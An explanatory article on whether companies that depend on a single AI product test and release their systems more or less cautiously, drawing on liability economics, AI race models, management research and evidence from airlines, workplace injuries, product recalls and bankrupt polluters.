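# Safety decisions in companies that depend on a single AI product

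## What it means for a company to depend on one AI product

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how much they depend on any one of them. Some sell a single system and would probably close if it failed or came out too late. Others also run a search engine, a cloud business or a car factory that would carry on without the AI. Both kinds of company have to decide how long to test a system, who may stop its launch and when to release it to the public.

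Suppose two companies have the same unfinished system, with the same faults, and engineers at both ask for three more months of testing. One company can pay its staff for years out of other income. The other has cash for ten weeks and will close if it launches late. Running out of cash gives the second company a reason to test less, but it also has nothing to fall back on if the launch goes badly, which is a reason to test more.

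Economists who study accidents use the word *care* for the effort and money that goes into preventing harm. Dependence on one product could raise or lower care. A company is *judgment-proof* when it could not pay in full for the harm it might cause, which weakens the threat of a lawsuit. The *survival motive*, the wish to protect future profits that the company would lose if it closed, pushes it to take more care. A company with several businesses has a separate reason to take care, *reputation spillover*, which is the damage that one product's failure does to the others. Economists have modelled these pressures formally, and their results depend on their assumptions.

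### Measuring dependence

A *single-product firm* is a company whose revenue or value comes almost wholly from one system, so that it would probably not survive that system's failure. A *diversified firm* has several substantial businesses, of which the AI product is one. Many companies fall between these two extremes, and management researchers have long seen diversification as a spectrum. *The Dominant Logic* (Prahalad and Bettis, 1986) describes Richard Rumelt's four categories from the 1970s (single business, dominant business, related business and unrelated business) as running from firms that stayed with one line of work to firms that spread into unconnected ones. Grand Canyon University's strategy guide for students defines a single-business firm as one that earns more than 95% of its revenue from one business, and a dominant-business firm as one that earns between 70% and 95% from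 one business.

Share of revenue is the easiest measure of dependence to find, but it is often a poor one for an AI company. A startup that has not launched has no revenue to divide. For other companies, survival without the product depends on whether the rest of the business could cover the company's costs, which revenue share does not show. Two companies may each earn 60% of their revenue from an AI product, while the other 40% comes from a steady business at one and from loss-making experiments at the other.

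Dependence can also be measured by the share of a company's value that investors attribute to the product. This works even if the product has no revenue yet. A robotics company might earn its revenue from consulting while its investors are paying for a robot that isn't on sale yet, and by this measure it depends on the robot. However, outsiders can rarely observe the figure. A private company gets a price only when it sells shares, and for a diversified company, someone has to estimate what each business would be worth alone.

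*Runway* is the time a company can keep operating before its cash runs out. A company that holds $60 million and spends $5 million a month more than it earns has a runway of twelve months. Runway gives a dependent company a deadline, which neither of the shares does, but it does not measure how dependent the company is. A company can draw its whole value from one product and still have enough money for five years, in which case it can survive three more months of testing. Managers can also extend the runway by cutting staff or finding new investors. A hurried launch could come from either dependence or a shortage of time, so the two need separate attention.

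A subsidiary can depend on one product while its parent does not. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Alphabet would survive Waymo's failure. The parent's executives decide how long to keep funding such a unit. A subsidiary is also a separate legal entity, whereas a division is part of the company, which is legally responsible for what the division does.

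It then matters who made a given decision. Prahalad and Bettis distinguish the managers of a business unit from the corporate managers above them. They draw on research by Joseph Bower, who showed that top managers influence unit managers' choices through the company's formal structure and systems. A unit head whose job would vanish with the product may well act like the founder of a single-product firm, even if the loss would barely affect the parent company. Prahalad and Bettis also argue that executives form their ideas about how to run a business while working in the company's core business, and sometimes apply them where they don't fit. An executive who learned to release web software early and fix it later could do the same with cars.

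### How startups get their money

Most AI startups live on investors' money until the product sells, and the money comes in rounds. In each round the company sells new shares at a newly negotiated price, and a company that has missed its goals may get worse terms or no money at all. Some investors also split a single round into *tranches*, parts of the investment that they pay only when the company meets a stated condition. In an example from AVC's *Milestone Based Investing*, a blog post by a venture investor, an investor agrees to put in $3 million for 25% of a company. The first million arrives at signing and buys 8.33%, the second arrives when the company ships its product, and the third when it wins its first contracted revenue. *Milestone Based Investing* calls tranches a bad idea all round, but they have spread anyway. According to Mondaq's *Milestone Money NVCA Standardizes Tranched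 Financings*, life-science companies have long used them, and software and technology startups have met them more often in the last several years. The National Venture Capital Association, the trade body for US venture investors, added terms for them to its model contracts in October 2025 (NVCA, 2025). Under a contract like the one in the blog post, an engineer who asks for another month of testing before the product ships is also asking the company to wait longer for its next million dollars. Investors in the self-driving company Cruise tied a far larger sum to a driverless launch.

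### The decisions to compare

Six kinds of decision leave enough of a trace to compare across companies:

- how long the company tests a system
- which release gates the system has to pass
- whether the company uses a staged rollout
- how it responds to warnings
- what it discloses after an incident
- whether it withdraws a product that has done harm

The number of days spent testing a model is hard to interpret without knowing who tested it and which version they tested. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) examines how much time outside evaluators get with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, before release. The European Union's code of practice for such models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet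 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators with three weeks or less can try known prompts and public tests and catch the obvious weaknesses. They usually have no time to design new tests, build the supporting software a model needs to perform at its full ability, or repeat failed runs, so they can miss a dangerous ability. Longer access also has drawbacks. The developer's staff must supervise it, the release may be delayed, and the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that the evaluators have tested a different model from the one that goes on sale. These figures cover only outside testing, and a developer may have tested for months on its own. There is also no matching figure from a diversified firm, so we cannot tell whether dependence on one product shortened the outside testing.

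A *release gate* is a check that a system must pass, or a person who must approve it, before launch. Several frontier developers have published theirs in safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts, compares these frameworks. The chipmaker Nvidia sorts its models into five risk classes. The second-highest class needs approval from a business unit leader, and the highest needs approval from an independent committee, such as the company's own AI ethics committee. Meta's framework rules out releasing any model in its "high" risk class. An important question about any gate is whether the person who makes the decision would lose a job or a fortune by saying no. A diversified firm can at least appoint someone whose pay does not depend on the product, but a company of forty people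 with one product may have no such person.

In a *staged rollout*, a company releases a system to a small group or area first and widens the release as results come in. Bengio and colleagues list this among the ways a developer can keep more options open in case of misuse or unexpected harm. For a company short of cash, it may also be a compromise that lets the company launch while limiting the release to one city. Slow expansion is therefore ambiguous evidence, because the company may be watching its results or may be unable to afford a second city.

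Warnings can come from a test, an employee, a customer or a regulator. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early alerts, or that they could not rule out a dangerous capability, and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. After an incident, a company also decides how soon to tell a regulator and how much to disclose. Dependence on one product probably matters most when the company is deciding whether to withdraw it, because it may lose all its income, while a diversified firm would lose only one line.

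### Why comparison is hard

If single-product firms tested less, dependence would be only one possible reason. Such firms also tend to be younger and smaller, with fewer specialists and fewer written procedures. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites a finding that fewer than half of organisations monitor their AI systems in use for accuracy, drift and misuse, and that among small firms 9% do. The finding is second-hand and concerns monitoring after release. Still, a gap that wide between small firms and the rest could easily be mistaken for an effect of dependence.

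*Diversification and the Size, Growth, and Profit Rate of Companies* covers 721 firms as of 1954. Larger firms operated in more industries, but the main activity's share of a firm's business had no clear relation to the firm's size. If the same holds for AI companies seventy years later, which is far from certain, then counting a company's businesses partly measures its size, and the share of its main product is a better guide to dependence.

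Failed firms leave few records. When a startup closes, its staff move on and usually nobody publishes an account of how it tested its product. Outsiders know about the companies that survived and the failures that hurt someone and led to an investigation. They are likely to miss a company that tested for an extra year, ran out of money and closed quietly, which is the kind of case that would show how caution can put a company out of business.

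Companies that publish their rules do so unevenly. Bengio and colleagues note that much of what developers know about problems during development and the results of internal tests stays undisclosed. Developers also revise their published rules. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of twelve frontier developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. Of the changes, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. The developers' own accounts of their revisions did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes, or 30% if a vague mention counts. A language model did the first round of coding, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Anthropic published full marked-up comparisons for its later revisions, while xAI gave no account of any of its revisions. California requires large developers to publish a framework and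 to justify material changes within thirty days, but a small startup may not have published one. Anyone comparing companies' release rules has to check which version each company had in force on the day of the launch.

### Competition hurries everyone

A single-product firm may rush because of competition, which diversified firms face too. Bengio and colleagues write that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind firms that put speed first, and that a developer that delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious companies. This is plausible, and people in the field often take it for granted, but the works that Bengio and colleagues cite for it are mostly mathematical models of races and analyses of incentives, rather than records of how long companies tested with and without a close rival.

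In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a race game of at least five rounds. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback at the end, up to a ceiling of 10%, 60% or 90%. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, players did not choose Safe more often under the 90% ceiling than under the 60% one, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

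In an exploratory analysis of 338 players' choices, people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had just done so. People who had fallen behind also chose it more than people who were ahead, although that difference was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis but not in another. No player could go bankrupt, so the experiment bears at most on the fear of losing a race, which can be as strong at a rich company as at a poor one.

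Competition may also lead companies to invest more in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company supplies a language model and several others build competing products on it. Competition generally leads the product companies to invest more in safety than would be best for the industry's total profit. The supplier may invest too little, because it does not collect the full value of the safety it provides. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, one respondent predicts that market pressure will push firms to release models they know to be harmful, as in the car and chemical industries. Another expects developers to want to avoid "an AI Three Mile Island" and the public and regulatory backlash that would follow.

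The best way to isolate the effect of dependence would be to compare a single-product company with a diversified one that sold the same kind of system in the same year, against the same rivals. The next best would be to compare one company before and after its finances changed. Real cases are seldom so closely matched, and in each case the company's age, its size and the state of the competition could also explain what it did.

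## Why dependence could weaken or strengthen caution

In economic models, whether a single-product firm takes more care than a diversified one depends mostly on whether it is more likely to close because of an accident or because it runs out of cash.

### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) modeled how much less a company has to fear from a lawsuit when it cannot pay the full damages. Someone who has $30,000 and faces liability of $100,000 will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000, because that is the most they can lose. A precaution that makes the accident one percentage point less likely is then worth $1,000 to the victims but only $300 to the person paying for it. Shavell also gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that plans a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The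 company may build the plant when it should not, and may then spend too little on making it safe.

In Shavell's model, *x* is the cost of care, *p(x)* is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and *L* is the loss if one happens. The efficient level of care, which is best for society, minimises *x* + *p(x)L*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. An owner who is indifferent to risk and has assets *y*, smaller than *L*, minimises *x* + *p(x)y* and so spends too little on care. Shavell shows that under strict liability, where injurers pay for any accident they cause, those with very few assets take no care. Once assets pass a certain level, care rises with them.

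The problem is less severe under a negligence rule, which makes injurers pay only if they took less than due care. Because meeting the standard removes all liability, firms find it worth doing even when their assets are worth somewhat less than the harm they could cause. Firms with very few assets still ignore the standard. The result also assumes that courts know the efficient level of care and set the standard there, which is difficult for a new type of AI system.

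Whether a company can pay for the harm it causes depends on its assets relative to that harm, not directly on how many products it sells. But a single-product firm is less able to pay than its accounts suggest, because an accident that leads to a large court judgment may also make its main asset, the product, worthless. A diversified firm can pay victims out of its other businesses, though *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) points out that even firms with considerable assets are judgment-proof if the catastrophe is large enough. A diversified firm can also put a risky product into a subsidiary, and victims of the subsidiary usually have no claim on the parent's money.

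Shavell's model treats care as effort, but the incentives change when care costs money. Trout credits the economist T. Randolph Beard with noticing in 1990 that a firm that an accident would bankrupt pays for care partly with money that would otherwise go to the victims. If the chance of an accident is 5%, a dollar of testing costs the owners about 95 cents. The discount shrinks as accidents become rarer, so it does little to offset judgment-proofness for unlikely catastrophes.

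There is good evidence for the basic effect. Trout reports strong support from studies of environmental harm, including Judson Boomhower's work on oil and gas companies. *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's introduction to that work, explains that taking large risks may be profitable for a company that can avoid paying damages by going bankrupt.

Companies in this position have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example, seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would go toward the $70,000 that the injurer could not have paid anyway. Governments can make insurance compulsory or require a minimum level of assets. But Shavell (2005) notes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that both rules may keep out parties with few assets whose activities would have been worthwhile. Insurance can also make firms less careful if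 the insurer cannot see how much care they take.

The company that a court holds liable may not bear the cost. In Tsoy's model of a language-model supplier and the companies that build on it, making the supplier liable for accidents can raise or lower investment in safety. In one case, it changes only the fees the supplier charges.

### Adding the value of survival

In Shavell's model, a company can lose only what it owns today. Trout describes a 2017 model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which the owners of an insolvent firm lose both its current assets and the profits it would have earned later, whether the firm shuts down or its creditors take it over.

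Suppose a startup has $20 million in the bank and future profits worth $280 million today. If the owners could lose only the cash, cutting the risk of a ruinous accident by one percentage point would be worth $200,000 to them. If they also count the future profits, the same cut is worth $3 million. The survival motive can therefore be very strong at a company with excellent prospects and little money.

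Firms in the model can fail because an accident leaves them with debts they cannot pay, or because profits are poor. Spending on care makes a ruinous accident less likely but leaves less money for surviving a bad year. A firm therefore spends on care until spending more would raise the risk of running out of money in a bad year by as much as it lowers the risk of a ruinous accident.

If accidents are more likely than poor profits to close a firm, it can take more care than is efficient. If poor profits are the more likely cause, it takes less care than is efficient, and less than judgment-proofness alone would predict, because it would not pay for all the harm it caused and also needs the money to stay in business. Evans and Gilpatric find the same pattern whether care makes accidents less likely or less severe.

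The efficient level here is the care a fully solvent firm would take under strict liability. That makes the model useful for comparing a startup with a rich diversified company, although the diversified company also has other products to protect. The model also suggests that one company could behave in both ways at different times. For a startup with three years of runway, an accident is a bigger threat than running out of money, but with ten weeks of runway the reverse is probably true. If so, its care should fall as the runway shrinks and recover after a funding round.

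It is less clear how well the model fits an AI startup. Evans and Gilpatric assume that the distribution of profits has a single peak, so that middling results are the most common and very good or very bad ones are rare. They recognise that this may be wrong for a company whose major new product could either succeed or fail outright. Suppose a hit would bring in $200 million and a flop almost nothing. Spending another $2 million on testing would then hardly affect the company's survival, because a hit would easily cover it and a flop would close the company anyway. A delay could still close the company if it turned a hit into a flop. Trout notes that when the distribution has two peaks, care often no longer rises or falls steadily with the firm's assets, but argues that the broad contrast between the two causes of closure still holds.

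The model also treats care as a pure cost. Evans and Gilpatric had pollution in mind, whose victims buy nothing from the firm. But up to a point, customers get a better product when it is safer, and they may pay more for it. A hospital might pay extra for a diagnostic system that makes fewer mistakes, and then testing improves the company's chances in both respects. Pedestrians, however, pay nothing for a driverless taxi's caution. Customers can reward only the safety they can observe, and in the research Trout reviews, the less they can observe, the further care tends to fall below the efficient level.

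Being close to bankruptcy can also change a firm's general attitude to risk. In *Debt Matters*, Gilpatric and Butler model the costs of financial distress, such as the expense of restructuring debts, and find that these can make a firm avoid risk or seek it, depending on how large the expected costs are. Economists had tended to stress risk avoidance, and legal scholars risk seeking. The model is about how much a firm produces, so it supports the general point about distress more than any claim about testing.

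### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a company worth $300 million has an AI system as its only product. Further testing would cut the chance of a serious accident from 5% to 1%. Any such accident would close the company and leave its owners with nothing. But testing would also delay the launch, and the company might run out of cash while it waits.

| Choice | Chance that the company survives | Expected value |
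|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 95% | $285 million |
| Test, if delay adds a 1% risk of running out of cash | about 98% | $294 million |
| Test, if delay adds a 20% risk of running out of cash | about 79% | $237.6 million |

Testing gains the owners $9 million if the company has plenty of runway, but loses them $47.4 million if it has little. They break even when testing adds a closure risk of about 4%, which is the four-point fall in accident risk divided by the 99% chance of avoiding an accident after testing. The company's value cancels out of that calculation, so a company worth $3 billion that faced the same odds would make the same choice.

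The owners' calculation leaves out harm to other people. Suppose an accident would cost the public $5 billion. Launching now exposes the public to an expected loss of $250 million. Testing first, with a 20% risk of closure, reduces that to $40 million, partly because a company that has closed cannot launch anything. The owners still prefer to launch now, by the same $47.4 million as before. The survival motive gives them a reason to avoid accidents, but how strong a reason depends on what the company is worth to them.

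Now suppose a diversified firm owns the same system and will survive whatever happens. The delay would cost it $30 million in lost sales. An accident would cost it $500 million in damages, after which it could repair the product and go on selling it. Testing reduces the expected damages by 4% of $500 million, or $20 million, which is less than the cost of the delay. So the firm launches without the tests, even though it has plenty of time and could pay every victim in full.

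Reputation spillover can reverse that decision. If an accident would also cost the firm's other businesses $2 billion, the total loss would be $2.5 billion and testing would save an expected $100 million. In this example, testing is worth the delay once spillovers exceed $250 million, bringing the total loss above $750 million.

In practice, managers do not know these probabilities, and slightly underestimating the accident risk can be enough to justify an early launch. If the single-product company's engineers believed that the accident risk was 2% before testing instead of 5%, the break-even closure risk would fall from about 4% to about 1%. The example also assumes that managers weigh the odds calmly, but behavioural theories predict that firms close to failure may not, and some managers will not abandon their only product at all.

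### When reputation spillover has force

Customers often cannot judge whether a product is safe, so they rely on the maker's record. In the research that Trout reviews, reputation can often make up for missing information and bring care closer to the efficient level. Reputation works less well as competition increases, whether because more firms enter or because their products become more alike.

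At a diversified firm, how much a safety failure in an AI product hurts the other businesses depends on whether customers connect them. A company has a lot to lose if it sells a chatbot under the same name as its email and office software, but it may have much less to lose if it sells the chatbot through a subsidiary with a different name. The head of the AI unit may also ignore damage to other units' budgets unless corporate managers hold that person responsible for it.

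Strong spillover could also keep a useful product off the market. If any fault would embarrass a much larger business, managers may hold back a system even when it is safer than what people use now. A long delay at a diversified firm therefore does not prove that the firm tested its product well.

Companies in the same industry also share a reputation. Trout discusses the damage that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 nuclear accident in Pennsylvania, would do to every developer. The company that caused it would bear only part of that damage, so each company has too little reason to prevent such an accident. Single-product firms are probably the most exposed to one another's failures, because they have no income from outside the industry. That might lead them to favour common safety rules, even if each had its own reason to hurry.

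### Applying the theory to AI developers

Trout applies these ideas to the companies that build frontier models and gives several reasons to expect them to take too little care, especially over catastrophic risks. Safety research has large upfront costs, and much of its benefit goes to rivals. Developers are in what Trout calls an existential race for market share, which favours other kinds of research. The industry is also young, with many venture-backed startups, and Trout expects overconfidence to be common. These pressures can combine, as when leading firms in a financially distressed industry stake everything on a risky new product to eliminate their competitors.

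Only some of these influences come from dependence on one product. Rivals would benefit from a diversified firm's safety research too, and its executives can be just as overconfident. The prospect of a government rescue also has more to do with size than with dependence. Trout notes that governments cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry fail, which limits how much companies expect to lose. A single-product firm that became important enough to rescue would have less reason to fear closure, so its survival motive would be weaker than the theory otherwise predicts.

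Trout proposes a law requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own together. Evans and Gilpatric prefer minimum asset requirements because they see financial distress as the source of the problem. Trout objects that a higher minimum would put more firms close to the point where they have to stop operating. Trout also argues that, besides setting prices, insurers can enforce safety codes, pay for research or refuse cover.

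Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI risks and could gain from compulsory insurance. According to the article, the company did not fund the research, which had support from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. The conflict of interest matters more for the proposed remedy than for the account of the incentives, which rests mainly on published economic theory and can be checked against it. The article's picture of developers' finances dates from 2025 and is out of date. Determining which developers are judgment-proof today would require current figures for their cash, debts and insurance.

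### Racing without any risk of bankruptcy

In two models from autumn 2026, companies race even though slow sales or high costs cannot bankrupt them, so the models separate the effects of competition from those of a shortage of money.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes three developers that each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Each improves its chance of a commercial prize by arriving sooner, but bears only part of the added risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three. In Gan's calibration, the racing developers take 18 months to go from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common limit on research, they would take 69. The 18 months is an assumption taken from a published scenario, and Gan fitted the strength of the contest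 to match it. The 69 months is a result of the model, but it depends on the same invented scenario.

Gan then removes the contest for the prize while leaving each developer to bear only its share of the risk. This closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common limit if racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 69% if the chance is 25%. The contest explains less of the gap if Gan first makes each developer count the whole risk. When one developer slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so risk falls much less than under a common rule.

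In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that choose their speed from moment to moment while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing by both is no longer stable, and they can hold each other to a slower pace. At levels in between, either outcome is possible. The fear of losing future profits affects these firms much as it affects Evans and Gilpatric's firms when accidents are the main danger. However, development has no direct cost in this model, so neither firm has to worry about running out of money.

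A race with rivals can lead to the same launch date as a shortage of cash. In the worked example, the single-product company with plenty of cash preferred to test. If a rival would take a tenth of the product's value during the delay, testing would be worth about $265 million, against $285 million for launching at once. The company would then skip the tests, even though its risk of running out of money was still only 1%. A loss of just over 3% of the product's value would be enough to change the decision.

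A launch alone does not show whether a company was short of cash or racing its rivals, but the two pressures should change in response to different events. A company that is short of cash should become more willing to wait after it raises money, even if its rivals do not slow down. If it is racing, it should respond to rivals' launches, and new money may help it go faster. Fudenberg and Koh add that firms find it harder to hold each other to a slower pace when they can hide new capabilities for a time before release. A company may therefore be reacting to what it suspects a rival has built, in which case outsiders have no public event to compare with its decision.

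## Safety at companies close to bankruptcy

Managers whose company could close within weeks may not weigh the odds as calmly as the worked example assumed. Management researchers disagree about whether such managers become more cautious or more reckless. Economists mostly find more accidents, injuries and pollution at companies that are short of money. Nearly all of that evidence comes from airlines, factories and other established businesses, so its relevance to AI startups depends on why those companies became less safe.

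### How managers respond to a threat

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) argued in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* that individuals, groups and organisations react to threats in much the same way. They take in less information, from fewer sources, and control passes to fewer, more senior people. Both changes make them more likely to respond in the way they know best. Researchers call this *threat rigidity*. Staw and colleagues based their argument on a review of earlier work, including experiments on stress, and collected no new data.

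Threat rigidity, the tendency to fall back on familiar habits and centralize control under threat, could make a launch safer or more dangerous, depending on a company's habits. A medical-device maker in trouble might cling to its test procedures, while a software startup might fall back on releasing quickly and fixing bugs later. If the chief executive takes over launch decisions from the head of safety, the person deciding is also the one who has to answer to investors, and a test engineer has fewer ways to get a warning heard.

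The theory is vague about what counts as a threat. Amabile and Conti (1999), who studied a company that was cutting staff, describe a threat as an outside event or circumstance that leads people to expect harm to their vital interests. By that definition, ten weeks of runway is a threat only if managers see it as one, and founders who have been this close to shutting down before every funding round may not. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research, found that the theory was popular but had developed little in four decades, and that researchers often strayed from its assumptions.

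James March and Zur Shapira proposed a model in which the same manager may take more or less risk, depending on where their attention is. It grew out of their research for *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (March and Shapira, 1987), which compared how executives think about risk with how decision theorists define it. Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, explain that managers in the model shift their attention between the aspiration level, which is the performance they hope for, and the survival point, where performance is so poor that the company fails. When managers focus on the aspiration level, they try to make up any shortfall and take more risk as it grows. If they focus on the survival point instead, they take less risk as performance declines, because they see each decline as bringing the company closer to failure.

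Suppose a startup needs 100,000 subscribers to satisfy its investors and will close if it drops to 40,000. With 90,000 subscribers, its managers will probably focus on the missing 10,000 and might launch a half-tested feature to win them. With 45,000, they will probably focus on the threat of closing, and the model predicts that they will protect what they have. Audia and Greve add that the survival point depends on a company's resources. If a rich parent company would keep the startup open with only 5,000 subscribers, managers with 45,000 would still focus on the shortfall. Under the model, a diversified firm could therefore take risks in a situation where a single-product firm would avoid them.

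The evidence is weak for the model's prediction that a focus on survival makes companies more cautious. *Variable organizational risk preferences* (Miller and Chen, 2004) reported the first tests of the model on data from organisations. Contrary to this prediction, poorly performing organisations took more risk as they neared bankruptcy. Other firms took less risk as their performance improved relative to their aspirations. These effects differed in strength, but not direction, between good and poor performers.

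In data on 11 listed Japanese shipbuilders from 1974 to 1995, Audia and Greve found that small shipbuilders took less risk when performance fell below the aspiration level, while large ones took as much as before or more. A shipbuilder with 589 employees counted as small. Audia and Greve treated factory expansion as the risky choice, because demand for ships swings widely and a shipyard is hard to sell. They found only six earlier studies that showed how performance below the aspiration level affected companies' risk-taking. Risk-taking increased in four of them, including Miller and Chen's, and decreased in two.

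In *Variable risk preferences in new firm growth and survival*, Wennberg, Delmar and McKelvie (2016) followed 14,760 new Swedish professional services firms for up to eight years. Most began with fewer than two employees. Entrepreneurs whose firms were in danger were more likely to try to grow out of trouble than to close, especially as the firm got older. Those who ran larger firms were less likely to close, but less likely to seek growth too. For an AI startup, trying to grow out of trouble would often mean launching something.

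Part of the disagreement may come from confusing what managers want to do with what they are able to do. Ref, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Motivation and Ability*, used experiments and company data to separate the two. On average, the motivation to take risks rose as performance fell further below the aspiration level, except for a flat stretch in the middle. Actual risk-taking peaked at moderate shortfalls, because companies in deeper trouble were less able to act on that motivation. The small shipbuilders may have stopped expanding simply because they had run out of money.

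A company that lacks the money to build a shipyard can still test less, and may do so to save money. A company close to bankruptcy could therefore look cautious in a study of investment because it cancelled its riskiest investments, even while it cut its safety checks. Denrell (2008), in *Organizational Risk Taking*, gives another reason to interpret the investment studies cautiously. If organisations merely avoid activities that went badly in the past, performance and risk-taking can be linked without any change in attitudes to risk. Records of accidents and other harm are better evidence about safety, though they reveal less about what managers were thinking.

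### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. Rose compared each airline's accidents in a given year with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) in the year before, so that the cost of an accident would not affect the margin used to explain it. Rose also accounted for differences in flight length, experience and international flying, the harsh conditions in Alaska, and changes in safety over time.

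An operating margin 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that would be a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The estimate is just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years. That comparison removes lasting differences between airlines, so it is harder to attribute the result to some managers being good at both profit and safety.

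The link between profit margins and accidents was strongest at the smaller airlines, where each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 2% to 3% fewer accidents. Margins had no clear effect at the largest airlines. The accident figures were too imprecise to establish a difference between the two groups. Records of less serious incidents at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986 did establish a difference, although airlines may vary in how many incidents they report. Rose suggests that regulators may supervise the largest airlines more closely, or that those airlines may have less trouble raising money.

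Even the smaller airlines in the sample were large for the industry, so the results don't cover startups. They also don't isolate the effect of depending on one business, because Rose left out the income of unrelated subsidiaries. An airline that could draw on a profitable hotel chain would look the same in the data as one with no other source of income.

Other researchers had found conflicting links between airline profits and safety. Peter Madsen, who studies risk-taking at Brigham Young University, argued in 2013 that they had been fitting a straight line to a curve. According to the university's summary, Madsen's study covered 133 US airlines and 915 accidents between 1990 and 2007. The risk of an accident was highest at airlines very close to their financial targets. It fell by 7% for every 10% that performance departed from the target in either direction. Madsen found the same pattern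 in 5,829 less serious incidents.

On this evidence, an airline far below its target was safer than one just short of it. This conflicts with Rose's finding less than it seems to, because the two studies measured different things. Madsen compared an airline's performance with its own recent past, so an airline that lost money every year could be exactly on target. Neither study singled out airlines that were about to go bankrupt. Madsen attributes the pattern to people taking risks to reach a goal, often without realising it. March and Shapira's model could also explain part of it if managers far below target had started to worry about survival.

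### Debt, cash and injuries

Profit is only a rough guide to how much a company can spend on safety. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) looked at debt and cash, using a US government survey of injuries at individual workplaces. When a company's debt relative to its assets rose by one standard deviation, injuries the next year rose by 5.6% of the average rate. Injuries that kept someone off work for at least a full day rose by 6.5%. Injury rates were not linked to debt in the same year or in later years, so accidents are unlikely to have driven companies to borrow.

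Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but the link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. They then studied three events that changed some companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad, the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, and large swings in oil prices.

Companies that gained cash from the three events generally had fewer injuries than similar unaffected companies, and those that lost cash had more, especially if they were already deep in debt. The estimates imply that increasing a company's cash flow by one standard deviation would reduce its injuries by about 8% to 12%. The events affected different companies, so a single hidden difference between companies is unlikely to explain all the results.

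Cohn and Wardlaw think that companies readily cut safety spending because its benefits come slowly and are hard to measure. The benefits of testing an AI system are also slow and hard to measure. Cohn and Wardlaw also found that companies with injury rates one standard deviation higher were worth 6.1% less. They could not rule out other explanations, but the link suggests that the cuts may have hurt owners as well as workers. A company that needs cash this month may still make such a cut.

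Customers may get less safe products from companies in financial trouble. *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) found that companies with more debt, or a higher likelihood of distress, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. To test whether financial trouble caused the recalls, Kini and colleagues used two events that cut cash flow across whole industries. They also found more recalls at companies that had more debt falling due when the financial crisis began.

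A recall happens only if a product is faulty and the company is willing to withdraw it. If companies in financial trouble delay recalls they should make, the number of recalls understates how much less safe their products have become. A single-product firm would have the strongest reason to delay, because a recall could cut off all its income.

### Before and after a bankruptcy filing

*Down the Tubes* (Ohlrogge, 2023) reports the largest effects. The study followed about 350 US companies as they approached bankruptcy, filed for it and, in some cases, emerged from it. All of them held Clean Water Act permits, which limit how much of each pollutant a facility may release. Ohlrogge matched each of their facilities with five similar ones whose owners did not go bankrupt. The two groups followed the same trend until about four years before the filing, when the bankrupt companies' facilities began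 to get worse.

As bankruptcy approached, these companies became about 50% more likely to exceed their permit limits than they had been four or more years earlier. Serious violations, in which a facility released at least twice what its permit allowed, rose by about 75% in the last two years before bankruptcy. The companies reported their own releases, so if those in trouble hid more of their violations, the true increase was larger.

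After the filing, violations quickly fell back to their earlier level and stayed there at companies that reorganised and left bankruptcy. Facilities that the bankrupt companies sold also tended to do better under their new owners. For example, the buyer of a pulp mill that had belonged to Red Shield Acquisition Corporation made repairs that previous owners had put off.

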